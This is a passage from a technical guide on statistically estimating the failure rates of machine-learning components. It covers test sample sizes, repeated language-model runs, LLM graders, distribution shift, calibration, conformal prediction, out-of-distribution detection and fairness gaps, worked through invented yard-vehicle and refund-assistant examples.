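
| Invented dataset | Error on test data | Model's estimate | Test error divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Running example | 1.8% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

The model assumes that its data represent the operational profile. If the test data do too, the two percentages in each row estimate the same quantity and should be close. In the running example, they differ by a factor of 3.7. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness. But the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data, as one would expect if empty cells contained undetected errors. Another possible cause is that many labelled cells surround training examples, of which the classifier gets only 0.05% wrong.

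There is also an arithmetical problem. For the running example, the results list a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.004899. The printed bound equals the mean plus 1.96 times the variance. The formula in the paper uses the square root of the variance, which would give

0.004891 + 1.96 × √0.000004 ≈ 0.0088.

The other two rows follow the same pattern as the first, within rounding. Either the column contains standard deviations under the wrong heading, or the bounds are wrong. Both 0.0049 and 0.0088 are far below the test error of 0.018, because the bound covers only the uncertainty from sampling and from estimating the profile, not wrong labels. The safety argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for a British defence laboratory separate these two kinds of doubt. The claim has a statistical confidence level, and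 the assessor separately lists the ways the assumptions could be wrong.

For images, the number of cells becomes unmanageable. A square needs 62,500, but eight dimensions divided just as finely would need about 15 billion billion. Dong and colleagues use another network to compress each image into a few numbers, eight for their underwater vehicle, then estimate the profile from these and test a random sample of cells. This makes the calculation possible, but a team must also trust that the compression keeps whatever causes failures. The network blurred the background in their underwater images, which might be harmless there, but in a yard at dusk the contrast between a person and the background could matter most.

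The yard team can keep the weighting formula but replace the vote with a safer method. It can define cells by light, rain, posture and distance, and have people label the test images in each. For cells without tests, it can assume that the detector misses everybody. This assumption is severe, because with an overall miss rate of 0.00094 in the tested cells, the detector would exceed its limit if more than about one encounter in 17,000 fell in an untested cell. The team can at least use the untested cells to decide which images to collect next, and inputs unlike any in the test data need separate methods anyway.

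### Rare failures and very low limits

When failures are very rare, even a team using a simulator can spend nearly all its time on encounters that go well. The team would have to simulate about a million encounters to see a one-in-a-million failure, and several million to estimate its rate. Dong and colleagues use a faster method, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones.

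Suppose the yard team simulates 1,000 encounters and ranks them by how close the detector came to missing the person, using its lowest confidence score while the person was in the path. The team keeps the worst 100 and creates random variations of them, retaining only those at least as bad as the mildest of the 100, until it has 1,000 encounters again. It then repeats the process. Each round selects about a tenth of what remains, so after six rounds the team has reached events with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes several thousand retained simulations, plus the discarded variations, instead of several million simulations.

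The method works only if the ranking guides the search towards the failure. If a network's confidence scores stay high until it fails to detect a person, they give no warning, and the search may follow another path and miss that failure. The resulting probability also applies only within the simulator. If the simulator never produces glare from wet paving, the estimate cannot include the effect of that glare, however the scenarios are sampled.

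Some limits on failure rates are too low to verify by testing before release. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that target at 95% confidence from testing alone would require about three billion flight hours without such an error. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to complete them.

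The yard's limit on harm has the same problem on a smaller scale. To show directly that the vehicle causes at most one serious injury per 100,000 hours, the operator would need about 300,000 hours without an injury, or 60 years for one vehicle. The fault tree reduced this to 1,500 hours of testing the detector, but most of the reduction depends on the assumption that the bumper will often prevent injury when the detector misses. Without the bumper, the operator would have to show that the detector misses at most once in 100,000 encounters, which would take about 300,000 encounters, or 30 years. A team with a very low limit therefore has to put much of its effort into showing that the safeguards fail independently.

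### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Suppose the customer service assistant is allowed to be wrong in at most 0.4% of its refund answers. By the same calculation as for the detector, 748 independent answers without an error would support this limit at 95% confidence. Asking 187 questions four times each also gives 748 answers, but they don't meet this requirement because the four answers to each question are not independent tests.

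How much the repeats are worth depends on why the model fails. If it gives each answer by chance, repeats reveal a lot. If it misunderstands certain questions every time, they reveal almost nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n,

where n is the number of questions and K the number of answers to each. Only the second part shrinks with more repeats. If questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking each one twice reduces the total variance by a third, and six times by five ninths. Even endless repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, whereas doubling the number of questions always halves it.

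*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides data on which kind of failure is more common. It contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four versions, which differ in names, order or layout but set the same task. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in all.

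The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors were independent, the stricter score would have been about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. So its errors must be concentrated in particular questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

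Rewording questions was more informative than repeating them. Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% of questions right on one try. If its tries had been independent, it would have been right on all four for 83.5% of questions, but it was right on all four for 93.8%, so each repeat usually gave the same result as the last. Results for different versions in a family were much closer to independent. The team testing the refund assistant should therefore spend most of a fixed budget on new questions and new wordings, and repeat only enough of them to find out how much the answers vary.

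These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in use. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Its mix of tasks also doesn't match that of any particular product. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. An assistant that examines customers' photographs of damaged goods would probably fail more often than one that answers only written questions.

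The definition of failure affects the scores too. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting this as failure lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Pan and colleagues would count a refusal as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. For refunds, an unnecessary refusal takes up some of a customer's time, whereas an invented rule could cost them money, so the team should count the two separately.

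A team also has to decide which measure matches its risk. For a customer who asks a single question, the relevant measure is the failure rate on one try, weighted by the operational profile. The stricter measure suits a process that has to work every time, such as an agent that runs the same check on 16 invoices before paying any of them. How consistently the model fails also affects which safeguards will work. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers can reveal intermittent errors, but it won't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as misreading the refund policy.

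### Agents and related test questions

Agents have more opportunities to be inconsistent because they take many steps. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five attempts at each task in two sets of tests. One set contains research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In the other, an agent serves airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculated the share of successful attempts, s, and scored consistency as (2s − 1)². An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

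An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Using only five attempts also makes an erratic agent's score slightly too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency on this scale is zero.

Consistency was low across all 15 models. Over 24 months of releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy. The agents coped well with deliberately introduced tool failures, but many were sensitive to how the instructions were worded. Newer models have improved faster on the simpler questions set by Kelly and colleagues, where Claude Fable's strict score rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. A high score on single questions doesn't show that an agent will complete a long task reliably,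 because one wrong step can make the whole task fail.

The airline tests also included too few tasks to establish a low error rate. An earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Five attempts at each task give 130 results, but from only 26 different tasks. Even if an agent never failed, 26 independent tasks could only support an upper limit of about 11% on its error rate.

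Different questions can also be related. In one reading test that Miller examined, 9,622 questions refer to just 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. For a mathematics test that asks each of 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error became 1.88 times as large. In the refund assistant's test, questions about the same policy clause are related in the same way, so the team should report the number of clauses as well as the number of questions.

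A team that ignores all this can mistake a random difference for progress. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that two tests of the same model can give scores that differ by more than the published gap between two models. Some teams try to remove the variation by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and still found inconsistent results. They concede that agents running at other settings may be less reliable than these results suggest. A team should test its assistant at the setting that customers will use.

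### When the grader makes mistakes

Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of answers, so they often ask another language model to grade them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the grader's errors distort the score. Suppose the refund assistant gives 5,000 answers and 20 (0.4%) are wrong. If the grader rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones, it will reject 18 wrong answers and about 50 correct ones. With 68 answers rejected, the assistant appears to be wrong about 1.4% of the time, more than three times the true rate.

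If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the score:

true accuracy = (share graded correct + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₀ is the chance that the grader rejects a wrong answer and q₁ the chance that it accepts a correct one. In the example this gives (0.9864 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.996, as it should. The team has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have graded, and Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample.

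For a component with a very low error rate, that uncertainty can be as large as the error rate itself. If the team's sample suggested that the grader rejects 0.5% of correct answers instead of 1%, the corrected error rate would be 0.96%, and if it suggested 1.3%, the corrected rate would be 0.06%. Both samples are plausible even if people check 1,000 correct answers.

It would be better to have people reread the 68 answers that the grader rejected. They would confirm that 18 are wrong, and the grader's false alarms would no longer matter. Since the grader catches 90% of wrong answers, the estimated total is 18 / 0.9 = 20. If it catches only 80%, the total is between 22 and 23, so the estimate is far less sensitive to mistaken assumptions about the grader. The assistant would still fail its test, because 20 wrong answers in 5,000 give an upper confidence bound of about 0.58%.

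Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. This is good evidence that the grader was not too strict, but an audit of rejected answers can't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted. To estimate that, a team needs a set of answers that people know to be wrong, preferably real mistakes by the assistant.

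That set may not remain valid when the assistant changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on multiple-choice questions and corrected both models' scores using a grader's error rates on one of them. On biology questions, the grader distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. One corrected comparison then favoured the weaker model, and its confidence interval excluded the true difference. In simulations, when the grader's error rates differed enough between the models, correction made the comparison less accurate. So if a supplier replaces the model behind the refund assistant, the team should have people grade a new sample of answers before comparing the two versions.

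## Estimating risk when conditions differ from the test data

The yard vehicle's detector misses 0.094% of people overall, just inside its limit of 0.1%. Suppose the operator wants to run the same vehicle at a second yard, where 60% of encounters happen by day, 25% on dry nights and 15% in night rain. If the miss rate in each condition stays the same, the overall rate will be

0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.15 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0051,

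which is five times the limit. The miss rates will probably change too, because the second yard has darker paving and its workers wear navy overalls. It also gets snow, which the team has never tested.

These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the training or test data and the data the component receives in use. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes two common types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when it rains more often. In semantic shift, new kinds of things appear, as when delivery robots start using the yard. An average failure rate includes neither, so a team has to estimate their effects separately before moving the vehicle.

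### Testing each condition separately

The easiest step is to break existing test results down by condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) did this for an object detector, using road images labelled by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 is wide, about 8% to 45%, because there are few cases. Even so, if the cases are independent, the detector is clearly worse in fog. An engineer should treat fog as a known weakness, although Herd and colleagues give it as an example of a condition where performance looks adequate and the team mainly needs more data.

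For conditions with almost no data, the method relies on a starting assumption. The test set contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method starts from a 50% chance of detecting such a truck, and the one miss lowers the estimate to 33%. That figure reasonably reflects how little is known, but using it in a fault tree would be a mistake.

Wrong condition labels can also hide a weakness. If a tenth of the clear-daylight cases were mislabeled as fog at dawn or dusk, the apparent detection rate for that condition would rise from 23% to about 63%.

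### Holding out sites and seasons

Breaking results down by condition works only for conditions that somebody has listed. To estimate the effect of unlisted differences, such as the colour of the paving, developers can test on a site that they kept out of training. Suppose they have recordings from five yards. They train five versions of the detector, each on a different four yards, and test each version on 5,000 encounters from the remaining yard. The five versions miss 3, 4, 2, 5 and 21 people.

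The average miss rate of 0.14% describes none of the yards well, because four are at or below 0.1% and the fifth is at 0.42%. If a sixth yard is no more unusual than these five, it has a one-in-six chance of having the highest miss rate of the six. Five yards are therefore too few for any confident claim about the next one, however many encounters the team records in each.

The team can also split the data by time, training on recordings from January to September and testing on those from October to December. If it instead divides the images at random, nearly identical images of the same encounter will end up in both training and test data, and the detector will look better than it is.

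A new location doesn't always affect a component's accuracy. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested predictions of where road users in Boston and Singapore would be six seconds later. 90% of the errors were below 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. The predictor assumed that every road user keeps its speed and direction. It used no images, so the result is little evidence that a camera-based detector would be as consistent across cities.

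### Simulated degradation

Developers who lack images taken in bad weather can simulate it by adding noise, blur, fog or snow to ordinary images. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this method on models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's scores on 15 artificial degradations with its scores on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation across models was 0.76 overall and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night. The low correlation for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness filter makes images lighter.

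Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. That may be true for choosing between models, but it is wrong for estimating a failure rate. Suppose artificial fog doubles every model's error rate and real fog triples it. The simulated and real error rates would be perfectly correlated, but the simulated rates would be a third too low. The yard team could use artificial rain to compare two versions of its detector, but it should measure the miss rate in real rain.

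Simulated degradation can also show which tasks fail first. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, June 2026) reports a test of Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and produces a planned path with a written explanation. The researchers applied eight degradations separately to each of 1,996 driving clips (four levels of noise, two of fog, darkening and brightening), for a total of 15,968 degraded runs. For each driving task, they looked for the highest noise level at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its error on clean images.

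They also measured how far each degraded path moved from the path planned on clean images. The average shift was about 4 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 22 metres when it changed. They sorted the runs with changed explanations into six bands by size of shift and called the top two, which averaged 76 and 124 metres, high-severity. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

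| Driving task | Highest acceptable noise level (95% interval) | High-severity share of runs with a changed explanation | The same failures as a share of all degraded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 50 (10 to 70) | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 (30 to 70) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 (30 to 70) | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 70 (50 to 70) | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 70 (50 to 70) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

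Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that the overall noise limit of 50 is too strict for most tasks, which tolerate 70, the highest level tested. The evidence for this is weak. Every interval in the table includes both 50 and 70. Across the clips with a task label, the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres against a permitted 2.209, so the overall limit would have been 70 if the error had been half a centimetre smaller. The 15% allowance also favours tasks that the model already does badly, since it permits an extra 0.37 metres of error at stop signals but only 0.20 metres in lane keeping.

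Their finding about severity is more convincing. Severe failures were about four times as common at stop signals as in lane keeping, although the noise limit at stop signals was higher. They suggest that noise rarely obscures a traffic light, but when it does, the model may drive on instead of stopping. An average error largely hides such failures. But the severity bands measure only the distance between two planned paths, and the researchers, who work at NVIDIA, had no data on whether any of these paths would have caused a collision.

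### Reweighting old tests

The calculation for the second yard is a simple form of reweighting, in which a team adjusts old test results to a new mix of conditions. In the general method, each test case x gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the new conditions / probability of x in the test.

Night rain accounts for 2% of encounters in the first yard, where the test data was collected, and 15% in the second, so each test encounter in night rain is given a weight of 7.5 when estimating risk in the second yard. The team needs only a log of how often each condition occurs in the second yard, not labels.

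The estimate can depend on very few cases. The first yard's random test might include two misses among its roughly 60 night-rain encounters, and those two misses would account for 88% of the estimate for the second yard.

Reweighting also can't provide evidence about a condition that never occurred in the test, such as snow, because the formula would divide by zero. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) found this limit in practice with models that locate a described event in a video. When the researchers transferred error margins between two datasets, reweighting fully corrected the margins in one direction but had no effect in the other, where the source dataset lacked some kinds of cases found in the target dataset.

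The method also assumes that the detector fails equally often on the same kind of input everywhere, so the description of the input has to include whatever affects failure. "Night rain" is too broad a description if the detector also misses more people when they wear navy overalls. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance without new labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from, but that a change in population and a fault in the data can occur together. For example, the second yard may have both more rain and a dirtier camera lens.

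### Calibration

The control program can't use an average for a yard to determine whether the detector is reliable at a given moment. Most networks attach a confidence to each output, and calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the network is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 marks with a confidence of 0.8 are people.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of outputs in its bin. In this invented example, the detector has marked 1,000 objects as people.

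| Confidence | Marks | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

ECE = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.036.

A low ECE is easy to overrate. A detector that gave every mark a confidence of 0.91 and was right 91% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be no help in telling correct marks from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and the mix of conditions, so overconfidence at night can cancel out underconfidence by day. For the yard, the most serious gap is that the table contains only marks, so there is no confidence to check for a person the detector misses.

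Confidence can also stay high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, "person" and "pallet", a difference of 5 between the raw scores gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. If the camera shows a delivery robot, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, and nothing in ordinary training makes the two scores similar for objects that are neither. In many networks, the difference between the scores tends to grow the further an input is from the training data.

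### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next output. It makes no assumptions about the model, so it works even with a badly calibrated one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the procedure. Suppose the yard team wants a margin for the estimated distance to each person the detector marks, and accepts a margin that fails 5% of the time.

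1. The team trains the detector, then collects 999 calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, it calculates a score, here the difference between the estimated and the measured distance.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950, rounding up if necessary. Suppose the 950th smallest score is 0.8 metres.
4. It puts a margin of 0.8 metres around every new estimate. If the detector places somebody 12 metres away, the control program assumes a distance between 11.2 and 12.8 metres.

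Step 3 works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition.

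The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* tested the method on image labels with a 90% target and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random draws, the average was 90.1%, but only 55% of the draws reached 90%. With enough data, a team can guard against an unlucky draw by choosing a slightly higher position in the list. To be 95% sure that the margin fails at most once in 1,000 cases, it needs at least 2,995 calibration cases, the same number as for the detector's own test.

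The guarantee also applies to all conditions together, not to each one. In the first yard, a tenth of encounters happen after dark. If the margin holds in 96% of daytime cases and 86% of night cases, the overall figure is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%, as guaranteed. But at night the margin fails in 14% of cases, nearly three times the allowed 5%. In one of the video tests, which used real data, the margins held in 87.9% of cases overall but only 75.2% in one group.

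The team can calibrate day and night separately if it has enough cases of each and can tell which applies. If it doesn't know the mix in advance, it can use the wider of the two margins for every case. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on mixes of 26 groups. The standard method fell short of its target for some mixes. Using the widest margin never did, but it was far more cautious than necessary.

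Dependent frames also break the guarantee. Suppose the 999 calibration cases are images from only ten encounters, with about 100 images each, and the distance error hardly changes during an encounter. The 950th smallest score then belongs to the worst of the ten encounters. A new encounter has a 1 in 11 chance of being worse than all ten, so the margin fails 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Distribution shift can reduce reliability further. In the image test, the researchers calibrated on clean images and then added noise. The set of labels was meant to include the right one 90% of the time, but it did so 87% of the time with the mildest noise and 50% with the strongest. For the road predictions, they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, and the margin held only 67% of the time.

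Adjusted methods restored the 90% for turning vehicles by widening the margin from 20 metres to between 30 and 37, but they require someone to specify in advance how large the shift will be. In the image test, the researchers chose this value so that one method met its target on mildly degraded images, but a developer who hasn't yet seen the new yard can't choose it that way.

### Uncertainty wrappers

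An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds an existing model and gives an upper limit on the chance that each output is wrong. Kläs and Sembach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, introduced the idea. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works. A scope model checks whether the system is where it is meant to operate, for example by its GPS position. A quality model measures things that make errors more likely, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree then sorts past cases into groups with similar error rates, and the wrapper uses fresh calibration data to set an upper confidence bound on each group's error rate.

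The same output can therefore have very different upper bounds on its chance of error. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, describes a traffic-sign reader that reports a 50 km/h limit in three situations. At 99.99% confidence, the chance of error is below 0.2% in the first, below 1.7% in the second, and could be as high as 100% in the third. Establishing the 0.2% bound requires at least 4,600 independent cases in that situation's group, with no errors.

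Unlike a network's confidence, a limit based on a rain sensor can warn the control program even when the detector hasn't detected anyone. But the wrapper can only use information available to the vehicle. Gerber and colleagues tested theirs on simulated pedestrians and recorded factors such as each pedestrian's distance and how much of them was hidden. A simulation provides these values for every pedestrian, but a real vehicle can't measure the distance to somebody it hasn't detected.

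They also tried to remove the tree's sudden jumps, such as a much higher limit at 15.1 metres than at 14.9. They concluded that the smoother methods were overconfident, but the calculation may have exaggerated the overconfidence. A tree gives thousands of cases the same estimate, which a tester can compare with their actual error rate. The results suggest that a smoother method gives nearly every case its own estimate. If so, the tester can compare each estimate only with a single right or wrong answer, which makes even accurate estimates look far off.

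A wrapper can only account for the factors on its list. If nobody lists navy overalls, the tree will group them with orange ones. The scope model is meant to catch inputs from outside the tested conditions, but teams don't always build one. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applied the method to blood samples, left it out because every sample came from the intended use. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification on uncertainty in AI systems that is still in development.

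### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A team can add an out-of-distribution detector, which detects unfamiliar inputs, instead of listing every factor. The detector gives each input a familiarity score, and the system switches to a fallback when the score is too low. Testers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. They also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one and is 50% for a detector that guesses.

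These detectors work much worse when the familiar inputs are themselves degraded. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested seven existing methods on heavily corrupted images. At the usual threshold, they let through 77% to 85% of the unfamiliar images, while random guessing would let through 95%. The network's plain confidence did worst, with an AUROC of 63%. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduced a method that reached an AUROC of 80% in a similar test, compared with 50% to 69% for older methods, but it still let through 56% of the unfamiliar images.

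The method with the best published score may work poorly on a team's own network and data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared methods across 17 kinds of images and found that the one with the best average failed badly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It also found that one supposedly unfamiliar test image was a copy of a familiar one. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 networks and found that results depended on the pairing of network and method, and were generally worst for inputs that resembled the familiar ones. The yard team would have to test its own pairing of network and method, using unfamiliar inputs that could turn up in a yard.

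The usual threshold is also impractical for a vehicle. If the camera takes ten images a second and 5% of ordinary images fail the check, the vehicle gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. To make false alarms rare, the team has to loosen the threshold, which lets even more unfamiliar inputs through. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error, since the detector may handle light snow well and still miss a crouching worker on an ordinary evening.

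### Carrying a threshold into new conditions

Whatever score a team uses, it has to choose a threshold for accepting an output, and this threshold may not suit other conditions. Patel and Jung (October 2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using systems that detect cars in laser-scanner data. Each system combined four networks trained from different random starts. One uncertainty score rose when the networks' estimates of a car's position differed, and another rose when their confidence that the car existed was low. The system rejected detections whose uncertainty score was above a threshold. The aim was to keep the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, within a limit.

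Patel and Jung chose each threshold in one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They moved thresholds from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, and from one public dataset to another with its own separately trained detector, then tested the reverse of each. They used a statistical test to check whether the target still held, though the result was sometimes inconclusive. When they treated every frame as independent, for example, the rate of wrong detections often exceeded a 10% limit after thresholds were moved to far objects or to rain.

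| Change of condition | AUROC | Wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far (KITTI dataset) | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Clear weather to rain (nuScenes dataset) | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, the share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%, because there were more wrong detections and they were spread differently over the frames. A team watching only the AUROC would have missed this, because the score separated right from wrong detections as well as before. When the dataset changed, the separation improved, but the scores shifted along the scale, so the old threshold accepted too many detections.

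The frames were not really independent, though. In nuScenes, they were half a second apart and showed the same cars from nearly the same place. The test was conclusive in 168 of 240 comparisons when each frame counted as a case, but in only 5 when Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one case. None of those 5 showed a target exceeded. So the data don't establish whether the threshold is safe in rain.

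For a limit of 1%, a team needs at least 299 independent recordings in each condition to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. At 20 seconds each, the 667 recordings needed for rain in daylight would take less than four hours to film, but the team would have to make them in different places and on different rainy days.

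Where a transferred threshold met the 1% limit by frame, it did so mostly because the system ignored cars, accepting at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target, a minimum share of real objects that must reach the software that plans the vehicle's path. In the yard, this second target would be more important than the first, because the vehicle may not brake for a person if the system rejects a correct mark.

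## Estimating unfairness, attack and data leakage

The yard vehicle's detector could stay within its error limit and still miss wheelchair users far more often than it misses other people. Somebody could print a pattern on a jacket that stops the network from marking the wearer. Anyone with a copy of the network might be able to work out whose images the developers used to train it. An overall failure rate reveals none of these problems, because it is an average over all people, assumes that inputs occur by chance, and includes only wrong outputs.

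### Choosing the groups and the error

The team starts from a harm and asks which groups might suffer more of it than others. In the yard, these could be wheelchair users, children, and people whose skin or clothing stands out less against dark paving. For a hiring tool, the team can take many of the groups from discrimination law. The team also has to know who belongs to each group. Testers can record this in staged encounters with volunteers, but an employer may have no data on applicants' ethnicity, and collecting it creates a new privacy risk.

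The error to compare is the one that does the harm. In the yard this is a missed person, since a false alarm costs only a few seconds. For decisions about people, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, define two common measures, which compare a group S with everybody else. In terms of a hiring tool, they are:

statistical parity gap = P(accepted | in S) − P(accepted | not in S)

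equal opportunity gap = P(accepted | qualified, in S) − P(accepted | qualified, not in S)

Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a job are qualified, and the tool accepts exactly the qualified applicants. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the statistical parity gap for women is −20 percentage points. Whether this is unfair depends partly on why a smaller share of the women are qualified, and developers cannot find that out by testing the tool.

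The equal opportunity gap is also estimated from less data, because it uses only the qualified members of each group. In one comparison, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) measures how well models identify patients who will return to hospital, using 43 readmissions from 38 patients in one racial group and 31 readmissions from 24 patients in another. If the true share of readmissions identified were about 50% in both groups, the measured gap would have a margin of error of about ±23 percentage points.

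### What a small group can show

Suppose the yard team stages encounters in night rain at the edge of the lamps' reach, a harder test than an average rainy night. The team already knows from a very large test that the detector misses 5% of people on foot under these conditions. The detector then misses 14 of 200 wheelchair users, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 11%, so the miss rate for wheelchair users may be slightly lower than for people on foot or more than twice as high.

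Even if the true miss rate is 7%, a test with 200 wheelchair users has only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference from 5%. To raise that chance to 80%, the team would need about 1,000 wheelchair users. With 200, the chance reaches 80% only if the true miss rate is about 10% or higher. The team should report this 10% figure with the count and the interval, because readers easily take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

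The 14 misses are still enough to judge safety. The lower end of the interval is 40 times the yard's limit of 0.1%, so if that limit applies to each group in each condition, the detector is unsafe for wheelchair users here, whether or not it is unfair to them. Showing that it meets the limit would be much harder. A test of 200 people without a miss would support an upper bound of only 1.5% on the miss rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require 2,995 encounters without a miss, and that many would take 30 years to occur naturally if wheelchair users account for 1% of encounters.

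Many auditors skip the interval and compare the gap with a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues show that this can both raise false alarms and miss real gaps. They trained a model to predict reoffending using COMPAS, a public dataset of US criminal defendants, and repeated this with 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small group, the gap exceeded a threshold of 10 points in roughly half the splits, so the verdict depended on the random split. In a census dataset, a large group's gap stayed below the threshold but was too consistent to be chance.

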